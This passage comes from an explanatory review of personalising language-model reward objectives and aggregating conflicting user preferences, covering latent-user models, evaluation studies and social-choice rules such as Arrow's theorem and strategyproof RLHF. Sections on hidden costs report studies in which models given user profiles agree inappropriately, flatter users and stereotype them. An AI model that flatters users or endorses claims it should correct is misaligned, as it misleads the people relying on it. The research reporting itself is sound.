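Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, tested a looser version on a tutoring assistant with six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs and worked examples. The assistant starts each new student from a mixture of preferences learned from earlier students. It then shows the student two answers to each of 24 questions and updates its estimate after every choice. The researchers measured how far the displayed answers fell short of the student's best style. On three groups of new students, the method removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable shortfall that came from picking styles at random. That was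 a little over half of what a rule could remove if it used the best weights for each student, chosen in hindsight. But language models played all the students, and the researchers built two of the three groups by recombining the same seven traits, so the students resembled one another by design.

**A hidden user variable.** In 2024 Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning, which replaces types with a short list of numbers, *z*, that can take any values. An encoder network takes a user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over *z*. The reward model then receives a value drawn from that distribution, along with the prompt and the answer. Training adjusts both networks so that the reward model predicts the user's choices, with a penalty if the distribution strays far from a standard normal. The penalty reduces overfitting to individual users and gives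 a user with no labels a sensible starting point.

For a new user, the developer runs a few of the user's comparisons through the encoder without retraining anything. But the encoder learned from earlier users how clicks relate to tastes. If none of them shared Farah's tastes, it may give her a *z* that predicts her choices badly.

*VISTA* (2026) infers the hidden variable from a few survey answers instead of comparisons. In a test on 686 people not included in training, a language-model judge rated its responses 1.2 points better suited to them than responses from the same system without any information about the user. The other systems tested made no significant gain. In a smaller test with 23 simulated users who had different tastes in food, the inferred variable worked better than a prompt stating each user's exact tastes. Part of the difficulty may therefore be getting a model to act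 on a description of the user, even an accurate one.

**A weighted mix of shared components.** The third design assumes that everyone cares about the same few qualities but weights them differently. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write a version that separates what users share from what is personal:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y), \qquad w_{u,k} = \bar w_k + \delta_{u,k}$$

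Each component *r*ₖ scores one quality, and all users share the components. *w̄*ₖ is the weight the population gives that quality, and δ is the user's deviation from the population weights. In practice, training finds the components, and they may not match qualities that people have names for. For a new user, the developer keeps the components and population weights fixed and estimates only δ.

Suppose the components are brevity and warmth, with population weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Farah's five pairs each contain a draft that is one unit briefer than the other and equally warm. If *w* is her weight on brevity, the best estimate maximises

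$$\log \sigma(w) + 4\log \sigma(-w) - \frac{(w-0.4)^2}{2s^2}$$

The first two terms reward *w* for predicting her one short choice and four long ones. The last term pulls *w* towards the population average of 0.4. The number *s* is how far people's weights typically lie from that average, and the developer has to estimate it from other users or choose it. If *s* is 1, the best *w* is about −0.49.

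Her choices give no information about warmth, so that weight stays at 0.3. If the assistant offers a short, cool draft and a long one that is one unit warmer, the score gap is −0.49 − 0.3 = −0.79, and the model predicts that she will pick the short draft 31% of the time. It would predict 52% for a typical user.

The same five choices lead to very different predictions under different assumptions:

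| Assumption about other users | Predicted chance that Farah picks the short draft next, if both are equally warm |
|---|---|
| Their labels reveal nothing about her | 20% |
| There are two types, as above | 22% |
| Weights vary widely (*s* = 1) | 38% |
| Weights vary moderately (*s* = 0.5) | 50% |
| Weights vary little (*s* = 0.3) | 56% |
| Everyone has the same weights | 60% |

Her labels are not enough to tell which row is right. A typical user, who picks the short draft 60% of the time, has a 9% chance of picking the long one at least four times out of five.

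An earlier method called LoRe requires each user's weights to be positive and add up to one, so with a single component it can't represent two users with opposite tastes. In Eldagla and colleagues' simulation of such users, LoRe with one component predicted 51% of choices, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. Boston University's *Teaching AI to Personalize* describes another method in this family, Personalization via Reward Factorization, which uses a handful of comparisons to build a profile of how much a user values traits such as humour or brevity.

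A developer can also put a user's past comparisons in the model's prompt and let it infer what the user wants, without fitting any parameters for that user. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a simple one-layer model that does this. For each past comparison, the model takes the differences between the two answers' features and multiplies them by +1 or −1, depending on which answer the user chose. It then averages the results and applies a fixed transformation, learned from earlier users, to predict the next choice.

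They proved that this can give the wrong probabilities for some users even with unlimited examples. For example, if there is one feature and the answers always differ by one unit on it, the average settles at 0.46 for a user with a true weight of 1 and at 0.99 for a user with a weight of 5. To recover the weights, the model would have to multiply the first average by 2.2 and the second by 5.1, but it uses the same multiplier for every user.

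The paper's theorem is narrower than its conclusion that binary choices make correct adaptation impossible even for expressive models. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that, under the Bradley–Terry model, enough varied comparisons from one known user reveal that user's weights. A larger model could therefore in principle learn to undo the curve. In the one-feature example, even the simple model gets both users' favourites right and is wrong only about how strongly they prefer them.

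Sun and colleagues' remedy is to also give the model response times, because people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. They report substantial improvements on simulated and real decision data. In a chatbot, though, response time also depends on how long the answers are and whether the user took a break.

### Do personal weights help real users?

Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from personal weights in either PRISM or Community Alignment. For 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, an existing non-personalised reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices. Fitting the weighted mix to the dataset raised this to 67%. Setting every personal deviation from the shared weights to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the improvement came from the shared weights. Personal weights also didn't help people with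 at least 250 comparisons or the participants in PRISM.

The researchers then kept 60 people out of training and treated them as new users. With five comparisons each, personal weights made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than the population's weights alone, because δ fitted chance variation in those five comparisons. With up to 50 comparisons, personal weights did no better or worse than the population's weights. The population's weights worked about as well for these new users as for the people who had supplied the training labels.

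A null result could reflect a weak method, so the researchers tested theirs on tastes they had planted. Among simulated users with conflicting tastes, one shared set of weights predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. When they inserted opposing preferences into PRISM's real data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong, stable tastes with this amount of data. It could still miss weaker tastes, or ones that its fixed representation of the text does not capture. Even among simulated users, it misidentified about half as someone else.

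Earlier results had looked much better, partly because of a bug. LoRe's published code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed the bug, LoRe's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%. LoRe's developers confirmed to them that the bug had affected the published figures.

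Personal weights may add so little partly because people mostly choose on general quality. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that only 11.4% of the feedback PRISM participants gave in conversations about values or controversial topics cited agreement with their own values as a reason. If two people with opposite politics both reject an answer for being vague, their labels look the same. This explanation also fits the marginal gain from personal labels in *PRISM-X*. It fits Community Alignment less well, since Zhang, Milli and colleagues designed that dataset to bring out differences in values.

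### How 65% and 54.6% can both be right

Zervas (November 2026) gives a more favourable estimate. The predicted win rate is 54% when the response is chosen based on the prompt alone and 65% when based on both the prompt and the user. If that is right, knowing the user adds more than twice as much to the win rate as knowing the prompt.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, got a more disappointing result when they had people judge finished answers. They used a language model to extract facts about each user from real chat histories, and three annotators marked which facts should affect the answer to a new prompt. Five language models then each wrote one answer with those facts and one without, and the same annotators compared the two on a five-point scale. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. The best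 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged only slightly above the neutral midpoint, and two open models wrote worse answers when they personalised.

The two findings measure different things. Zervas's figure is about choosing the best response for a user, which can mean keeping a good generic one. Zhang, Liu and August's models had to use the facts about the user every time, even when the generic answer was already fine. For example, mentioning a user's interest in hiking doesn't help when she asks for the boiling point of ethanol.

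The 54.6% of personalised answers counted as "no better" include those that annotators rated equal, so the figure does not mean that personalised answers usually lost. The other 45.4% were rated better. If 25% of all comparisons had been ties, annotators would have preferred the personalised answer in 45.4 of every 75 comparisons without a tie, or 61%. The near-neutral average ratings suggest that the real result was less favourable than that.

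The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers, and agreed with one another only modestly (weighted kappa 0.31). In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator who knew nothing about the user preferred the personalised response in 37.5% of comparisons. This rose to 45.2% for the same responses when the evaluator saw the user's true profile. So evaluators who don't know the user undervalue personalisation, but even an informed evaluator preferred the generic response slightly more often.

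Finally, 65% is a prediction. A system that picks the response with the highest estimated win rate tends to pick ones whose estimates are too high, so the actual rate can be lower unless the estimate comes from choices that weren't used to select the response. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared pairs of real answers that had been screened for substantial differences. They preferred the answer that used personal memories in 38.7% of cases and the one without them in 41.9%, and judged the rest about equal. Telling the models to personalise more aggressively lowered the share of cases in which people preferred the personalised answer to 34.6%, while telling them to be conservative raised it to 43.3%.

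A system therefore gains by personalising selectively, but current models are bad at this. In Zhang, Liu and August's study, each annotator judged about 20% of the facts to be relevant to a given prompt, while language models marked 40 to 60% as relevant. Training a small model on the annotators' judgements brought its judgements much closer to theirs. *UXBench Pro* found that a profile helps most when the right answer depends on the user and the conversation has not yet revealed how. It also suggests that some of the failures are due to shorter answers. Most assistants wrote less when they had a profile, and those that shortened their answers most had the largest drops in preference. GPT-5.5, which did not systematically shorten its answers, was the only assistant that benefited from profiles for every type of user.

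### Narrower answers, stereotypes and flattery

Personal information can also change an answer in ways the user cannot see. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on the same questions with and without a user profile and memories of past conversations.

To measure narrowing, they combined 100 requests for advice with 50 invented people, collected about 20 possible suggestions for each request, and marked which would be useful to each person. They needed these marks because a model is often right to leave suggestions out, such as meat dishes when a vegetarian asks for recipes. They then counted how many suggestions the models offered. When the models had profiles and memories, their results were 41.7% worse on average for narrowing, 45.9% worse for unnecessary use of personal details, and 61.7% worse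 for sycophancy.

These figures come from a stress test in which the researchers deliberately used questions that the models could answer without knowing the user, and memories that resembled the question but did not help to answer it. Many everyday requests are not like that. Still, a user who sees only the answers she receives could not know which suggestions she had missed.

The omissions become stereotyping when they depend on who the user is. Wang, Wu and colleagues measure this for a given suggestion, such as asking for a higher salary, by looking only at people who would find it useful. Their measure is how often a model omits the suggestion for those with a particular attribute, minus how often it omits it for the rest. If a model omitted it for 40% of the women and 15% of the men, the measure would be 25 percentage points.

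Demographic details often do not show what people want, which weakens the case for tolerating stereotyping. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) compared the values expressed in a model's answers with each user's own. With Qwen3-8B, the correlation was 0.08 when the prompt gave the user's demographics, 0.10 when it gave no information about the user, and 0.54 when it listed the values that mattered most to that user. Models also overgeneralise from what users do. Among the doubtful facts that Zhang, Liu and August's annotators flagged, the most common fault was drawing a broad conclusion from little evidence, such as deciding that someone was learning French because they once asked for a translation.

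The best-measured drawback of personalisation is sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected or questioned. The paper tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite such agreement, each from an invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini.

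The controls help to explain why. A profile of a different person had little effect, so extra text about a person was not enough to cause the problem. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, but a long personal conversation raised it by about 2 points, even when it came from a different person. The models were apparently responding both to a match between the profile and the message and to the social tone of the earlier conversation. None of this involved a reward model for individual users, so a developer can cause the problem just by adding a memory feature to a model trained on pooled labels.

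Sycophancy also depends on the assistant's role. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Personalisation made the models more emotionally accommodating, but whether it made their judgements less independent depended on their role.

### The case for personal objectives

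Gârbacea (2026) argues in the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers should accept these risks and manage them. Gârbacea first claims that no method of combining conflicting preferences is neutral, citing Arrow's impossibility theorem as motivation. The theorem shows that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once, though Gârbacea concedes that it does not apply directly to reward models. Gârbacea also argues that a pooled objective aims at an average user who may not exist, and that a personal objective can serve people with minority tastes better without making anyone else worse off.

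An assistant that always follows the majority preference can still leave most users wanting something changed. Suppose 60% of users share the majority preference on each of length, formality and use of examples, and that these three preferences are independent of each other. The assistant then gets all three right for only 0.6³, or about 22%, of users, and the other 78% would want at least one changed.

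The evidence is weakest for the third step. Eldagla and colleagues' new users were slightly worse off with personal weights based on five comparisons, and people often preferred answers that ignored their memories. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% on the LaMP benchmark, but that benchmark is built from reviews, emails and other texts that users had written. Predicting how someone writes is different from giving them an answer they prefer. A developer could help some users with less risk of harming others by keeping the shared objective for each user until a personal one predicts that user's new choices better, though for many users that might never happen.

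Gârbacea answers the objection that pooled models are good enough by noting that satisfied users have never seen the alternative. That is true, and it is a reason to run the comparison, but it doesn't show which model users would prefer. Gârbacea's reply on cost is more convincing, because one system can already serve thousands of small personal add-ons to a model from a single graphics processor. Computing power is therefore a smaller obstacle than labels.

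**Privacy.** A model of someone's preferences can reveal more than the person meant to disclose, such as political views or health problems inferred from seemingly innocent choices about topics and style. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) adds that a personalised answer can expose information unrelated to the request, as when an assistant drafting an email to someone's employer mentions a medical appointment. Gârbacea proposes that companies collect as little as possible and let users see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. This limits the damage but can reduce accuracy, because a method that uses data from similar users has to record enough about each person to work out who is similar.

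Learning a separate objective for each user solves the problem of mixing different users' preferences together, but it doesn't close the gap between what someone clicks and what is good for them. Users who enjoy praise and later regret it would each get a model that had learned to flatter them. Each model might flatter more effectively than one trained on pooled labels, because it would be fitted to what that user likes to hear.

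Users' preferences also change, and old labels then misrepresent what they want. Gârbacea proposes treating fairly stable preferences, such as communication style, differently from those that depend on the situation. But telling them apart takes repeated labels from the same person over time, which developers lack. A system can instead ask users what they want. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) counts failing to ask as an error, alongside personalising too much. The question has to be specific, because people's general statements about their tastes are a poor guide to what they will choose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes a study in which 60 readers stated their literary preferences and then each chose between 100 pairs of texts. The statements were of limited use for predicting the choices.

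Learning a separate objective for each user can affect other people. Some users would like an assistant that confirms a false rumour or helps them harass a neighbour. Gârbacea therefore argues for *bounded* personalisation. Developers could freely adapt tone, length, format and level of expertise, but they would need safeguards for sensitive topics and would keep accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

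Learning a separate objective for each user deals with the clearest cases, but even for the email assistant, it is hard to separate choices that mainly affect the user from those that affect other people. Gârbacea counts tone as mainly affecting the user, but a customer who receives a two-line reply may find it rude, and that customer never gave a label. When several people must share one output, such as a summary posted to a whole team or a rule for removing comments from a forum, separate objectives don't help, because the developer still has to decide how to combine them.

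## If everyone must share one model, how should their labels be combined?

A team summary is one of several cases where personal objectives aren't enough. A new user has given no labels, so an assistant needs a default. Safety limits must also apply to everyone, since a rule against explaining how to make a nerve agent protects nobody if users can opt out of it. Other decisions mainly affect people who never use the system. For example, in one dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, people choose which of two patients should get a kidney.

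In all of these cases the developer needs to state an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning many people's preferences into one objective. Pooling everyone's comparisons already applies one, the Borda score, but this rule follows from the training loss, so the developer never has to defend it.

### One table, four rules

Suppose an assistant posts one summary of each meeting to a department. Summary X lists the decisions, Y is a full account and Z is a one-page digest. Half the staff attended and slightly prefer the list. Another 30% were absent and need the full account. The remaining 20% read on their phones, where the full account is nearly unusable.

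| Summary | Attended (50%) | Absent (30%) | On phones (20%) | Borda score | Average utility | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (list) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Y (full account) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.1 |
| Z (digest) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

If people always choose the summary they value more, X beats each of the others by 70% to 30%, so a majority rule picks X, which also has the highest Borda score. Y has the highest average utility. A rule that protects the worst-off group picks Z, which is nobody's favourite but gives everyone a utility of 0.5. None of the labels are mistaken in this case, and collecting more of them would not change any of these results.

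### The case for averaging

The main theoretical argument for averaging is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences between gambles follow expected-utility theory, which values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. It also assumes that the developer's preferences on behalf of the group follow this theory, and that the developer is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Under these assumptions, the developer's objective must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant.

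The proof starts with two gambles that give everyone the same expected utilities. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the developer must be too. The developer's valuation can therefore depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. For each person and for the developer, a coin toss between two gambles is worth the average of their values, and other odds give the corresponding weighted average. The developer's valuation must then be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant, because only functions of that form preserve all these averages.

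The theorem does not require the weights to be equal. It does not even require them to be positive, unless the developer must also prefer whatever everyone prefers. Giving everyone equal weight is a further judgement about fairness.

One can also reject the second condition. Suppose one output gives Ana 1 and Ben 0, and another gives Ana 0 and Ben 1. If the two outputs are equally good, expected-utility theory implies that a coin toss between them is just as good. Many people would say the coin toss is better because it gives both a chance. Anyone who believes this can consistently reject Harsanyi's conclusion.

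Averaging is difficult in practice because it needs everyone's utilities on a common scale. Suppose the developer rescales the table so that each group's favourite summary is worth 1 and its least favourite 0. The averages become 0.70 for X, 0.55 for Y and 0.29 for Z, so the same rule now picks X. People who always choose what they value more would make the same choices on either scale, so the developer can't tell from comparisons which scale is right.

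*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) combines stakeholders' views about a transplant policy by treating each person's weights as a vector, scaling the vectors to the same length, and averaging them. The paper notes that a different scaling would work in a similar way. The averaging requires some scaling, and the choice affects how much each person's strongest concern counts.

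### Protecting the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls argued for arrangements that are best for the worst-off members of a group. On this principle, the model should write the digest, because people who attended can manage with it, whereas the full account leaves phone readers with almost nothing, and its small benefit to many people should not outweigh that serious loss to a few.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a training method. The method first sorts labellers into groups and fits a reward model for each, using the same alternating procedure as the personalised models that assume a few types of user. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest expected score and updates the model to raise that score, with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

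In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, an ordinary reward model correctly predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model. For one pair of groups, ordinary RLHF on the ten-to-one data won 55% of comparisons by the larger group's standard and 45% by the smaller group's, while the max-min method won 57.5% and 60%. These results show that the method can work when groups are clearly distinct, but they are weak evidence about real users, because the test used only 50 prompts and a language model supplied both the labels and the judgements.

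The method also requires knowing how well off each group is, but comparisons reveal only the gaps between a group's scores. If we subtract 0.45 from every score of the people who attended the meeting, their predicted choices stay the same. But Z's lowest score falls to 0.05, so the rule now ranks Z below X and Y, whose lowest scores are still 0.1. A developer can fix the zero point by measuring each group's gain over a common baseline, such as the reference model, but must still decide what counts as an equal gain.

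When data is anonymous, one comparison per person is not enough to determine which of two outputs a more egalitarian rule should favour, according to research that Halpern and colleagues survey. Two linked comparisons per person can be enough, but only under assumptions about how people's preferences are structured.

The main objection to the rule is that it ignores how many people are in each group. It would still pick Z if phone readers were one in a million and everyone else preferred Y to Z. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides people into groups, because a small group that does badly can go unnoticed when it is counted as part of a larger one that does well.

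**A minimum for everyone.** Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a compromise that maximises average utility while keeping each person at or above a floor. Suppose the floor is 0.3 and the assistant can vary what it posts from meeting to meeting. The best policy is to post Y 60% of the time and X 40%, which gives an average utility of 0.572 and leaves phone readers with exactly 0.3. They prove that such a policy also maximises a weighted average in which the people at the floor count for more. In this example, phone readers' utilities would count 2.2 times as much as usual.

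**A scale between the two rules.** Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use a family of rules with a setting ρ for how much inequality matters:

$$W_\rho = \big(\text{average of } u^{\,1-\rho}\big)^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

At ρ = 0 this is average utility, and as ρ grows it approaches the lowest utility in the group. At ρ = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the rule uses the geometric mean of the utilities instead. Among the three summaries, Y wins until ρ reaches about 0.93, and Z wins from there on. X, the majority's choice, never wins.

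Every rule in this family satisfies six conditions from welfare economics. One of them requires the result to stay the same if two people swap utilities. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses rules that satisfy six such conditions. It estimates a reward model for each person before combining the scores, so the developer can see the trade-offs. This requires enough labels from each person to estimate a separate model, and a shortage of those labels also limits personalisation.

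### Majorities, and conditions a fair vote should meet

A majority rule needs no common scale because it only counts how many people prefer each option. Exaggerating the strength of a preference therefore has no effect, but neither does a real difference in strength. The majority's choice, X, gives absent staff 0.1, when Y would have given them 1.0. If the same people are absent every week, they repeatedly get the worse result.

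Average utility has not always been the benchmark for judging voting rules. Social choice theorists often write down conditions, called axioms, that any reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) applies two of them to reward models:

- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers one output to another, it gets the higher score.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores produce that ranking.

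For the summaries, the second axiom requires the order X, Y, Z. The Borda score gives the same order, but it violated the axiom in the earlier example with three email drafts, where it ranked the full letter first although a majority preferred the short one. *Optimal Voting* (2026) reviews a different defence of Borda, a proof that, with many voters, it maximises average utility if everyone's utilities for the options are independent and spread evenly over the same range. The summaries don't fit that assumption, because phone readers can't use what helps absent staff.

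The earlier example of the rude draft showed that a reward model with too few features can violate Pareto optimality. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the model's features cover everything that matters to its only labeller. Suppose a user cares mainly about accuracy and slightly about brevity, and compares three drafts. Draft A is much briefer than B. Draft C is slightly longer than B and slightly more accurate, so she prefers C to B. She prefers A to both, because the large difference in length outweighs C's small advantage in accuracy.

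If the total weight the reward model can put on its features is limited, it fits the labels best with nearly all of that weight on brevity. It then predicts the two comparisons with A confidently, because the differences there are large, but it scores C below B, contrary to the only labeller's preference. With several labellers, the developer doesn't need to impose such a limit. When people disagree about a feature, a large weight on it makes some of their choices look very unlikely, which raises the training loss, so training keeps the weight down.

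Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can also occur with more flexible models, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. For linear scores, they restore Pareto optimality when the compared outputs differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. Few real datasets meet this condition, and majority consistency can fail even when it holds.

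They consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, than when the voters are thousands of people, who will rarely all agree. But a method that can overrule a unanimous group may also overrule a large majority.

A linear reward model may also be unable to express the ranking that people want. If it scores drafts only by length, it can put the shortest or the longest first, but never the medium one. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) therefore adds a correction to each output's linear score. It uses the smallest total correction that makes the scores agree with every unanimous preference and with as many majority preferences as can fit in one ranking.

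The corrections exist only for outputs that people have already compared, so a deployed model must score new outputs without them. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each pair it gets wrong. On a dataset of real deliberations that records who gave each label, its linear scores violated the two axioms 16% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

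### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, who may rank the options in any order. The rule must always return a complete and consistent ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

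- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- *Independence*: the group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- *No dictator*: there is no single person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

The theorem does not apply directly to reward models in general, because it assumes that the rule uses only rankings. Average utility meets all three conditions if independence is restated to mean that whether Y beats X depends only on what people gain from X and Y. Park and colleagues mention this way around the theorem as a reason to combine numerical scores instead of rankings. A language model also doesn't have to produce a ranking. It can give different answers at different times, as a model trained with Nash learning does when majorities form a cycle.

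But the numbers help only if they are comparable between people. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if stretching or shifting each person's utilities separately must leave the group's ranking unchanged. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this, because each person's numbers then depend on which options are on the list. Adding a third option can therefore reverse the group's ranking of the first two.

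Pooled comparisons are closest to Arrow's setting when people choose consistently, because the labels then reveal only rankings. In that case, a Bradley–Terry model fit to every pair violates Arrow's independence condition. Adding a clumsy copy of the full letter put the original letter ahead of the short draft, although nobody had changed their mind about those two. Majority voting satisfies the condition but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

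Real preferences may also be less varied than Arrow assumes. If drafts differ only in length, and everyone likes a draft less the further it is from their ideal length, majority preferences can't form a cycle. Developers still have reason to ask which of Arrow's conditions a rule gives up, and whether that matters for the outputs in question.

### Rules that reward agreement across divides

Bridging rules favour outputs that opposed groups both endorse. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes two versions. The simpler one scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. If staff approve of any summary worth at least 0.5 to them, it picks Z, the only summary that all three groups approve. If they approve only of summaries worth at least 0.6, every summary has a group that rejects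 it, so the rule can't choose between them.

The second version comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add context to posts. It doesn't need to know anyone's group in advance. In simplified form, it predicts person *p*'s agreement with statement *s* as

$$\mu + i_p + i_s + f_p f_s$$

Here μ is the average level of agreement, and *i*_p reflects how readily this person agrees with statements in general. The product *f*_p *f*_s is the agreement that comes from the person and the statement being on the same side of the main divide. The remaining term, *i*_s, is the statement's appeal to both sides, and the rule ranks statements by it.

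Suppose 80% of users are on one side of a divide. They approve of one statement 90% of the time, while the other side approves of it 10% of the time. Both sides approve of a second statement 60% of the time. The first statement has more approval overall, 74% to 60%. But with μ at 0.5, its *i*_s is 0, because the divide explains all the variation in its support. The second statement wins because its *i*_s is 0.1.

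The argument for bridging is that people should be able to accept a shared output from a system they didn't choose. Bridging protects a minority from being outvoted if that minority is one side of the main divide. But users who need captions or plain language may be spread evenly across both sides, in which case a model with a single divide would give them no special protection.

Bridging also has trouble with disputed facts. *Community Notes* (2025), on fact-checking across languages, warns that bridging algorithms favour topics where users can agree and may neglect claims that are contentious but verifiably true or false. An assistant trained this way might learn to avoid a clear answer about vaccine safety because one side dislikes it, so approval from both sides is a poor substitute for checking answers to factual questions.

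*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using a bridging score as the reward for training a language model. A reward model would first predict how different types of user would rate a note, and the bridging algorithm would then use those predictions to estimate how much the note appeals across groups. The paper presents this as a research agenda and does not report a test of it.

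### Why labellers may gain by lying

All of these rules treat people's reports as true. Suppose the department uses the worst-off rule and asks staff to report their own utilities. The people who attended prefer X, so they claim that Y and Z are worth nothing to them. The lowest reported utility is then 0 for Y and Z but 0.1 for X, so the rule picks X. The rule is meant to protect the worst-off, but here it gives the largest group its favourite and leaves absent staff with 0.1 instead of 0.5.

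The same trick works against averaging. If the people who attended report 1 for X and 0 for the others, X's average rises to 0.65 and Y's falls to 0.32. Labellers who give comparisons can't report numbers, but they can misrepresent their order of preference, as the majority did in the earlier Borda example by pretending to like the clumsy draft.

A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two methods designed for diverse labellers, MaxMin-RLHF and one that maximises a cautious estimate of average utility, are not strategyproof. For the second method, it gives an example in which one dishonest labeller destroys almost all the achievable utility. That labeller claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, and so gains influence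 over the features that do matter.

Any method that fully protects against strategic labelling (a strategyproof method) can, in the worst case, deliver as little as 1/*k* of the best average utility, where *k* is the number of labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Following one person fails when everyone else wants the opposite, and choosing between two options fails when both are nearly worthless.

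One compromise is to estimate each labeller's weights separately and take the median weight for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five labellers' weights on brevity are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If the last labeller exaggerates enough to raise their estimated weight to 1,000, the average rises from 4 to 202, but the median stays at 3. Under further assumptions, including that training can adjust each feature independently, nobody can gain much by lying, and the possible gain shrinks as each person gives more labels.

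The median guards against exaggeration by ignoring how strong preferences are, even when the strength is real. In the college-admissions example, most students lose slightly from reading about the Pell Grant, but the others gain enough to make the average effect positive. The median effect is still a loss, so a developer who uses the median will leave out the grant information.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study another strategyproof rule, the *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and does what that person wants. Lying can't help, because a person's report matters only if that person is picked, and then telling the truth gives them their best result. For the three summaries, the rule posts X 70% of the time and Y 30%, so average utility is 0.536, about 14% below what always posting Y would give. The loss has no upper limit in other cases, such as when a small group has a lot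 at stake and almost everyone else has a weak preference the other way.

They also prove that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof if four conditions hold: labellers choose without error, their utilities are weighted sums of features, the assistant faces the same mix of choices as in training, and it reproduces the split in people's choices instead of amplifying it. The overall effect is then the same as consulting a random labeller on each request. This is consistent with the Borda example, where labellers could gain by lying because the assistant always wrote the top-scoring draft. If the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak, labellers again have an incentive to lie.

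Park and colleagues instead attach costs to labellers' reports. In the standard version of this idea, from auction theory, people pay for the harm their report causes others. If the people who attended get X by lying, the other two groups' contribution to average utility falls from 0.32 to 0.15, so the liars owe 0.17. Their own gain adds only 0.05 to the average, so they would lose by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that such payments are often impractical, and it is hard to imagine charging people for a thumbs up.

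### Tests with real people

Very few experiments have compared these rules on a language model using real people's labels. Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early and unusually direct one. They put participants in Britain into groups of four or five, and each participant wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter model used these opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, and an aggregation rule used these predictions to select the winner.

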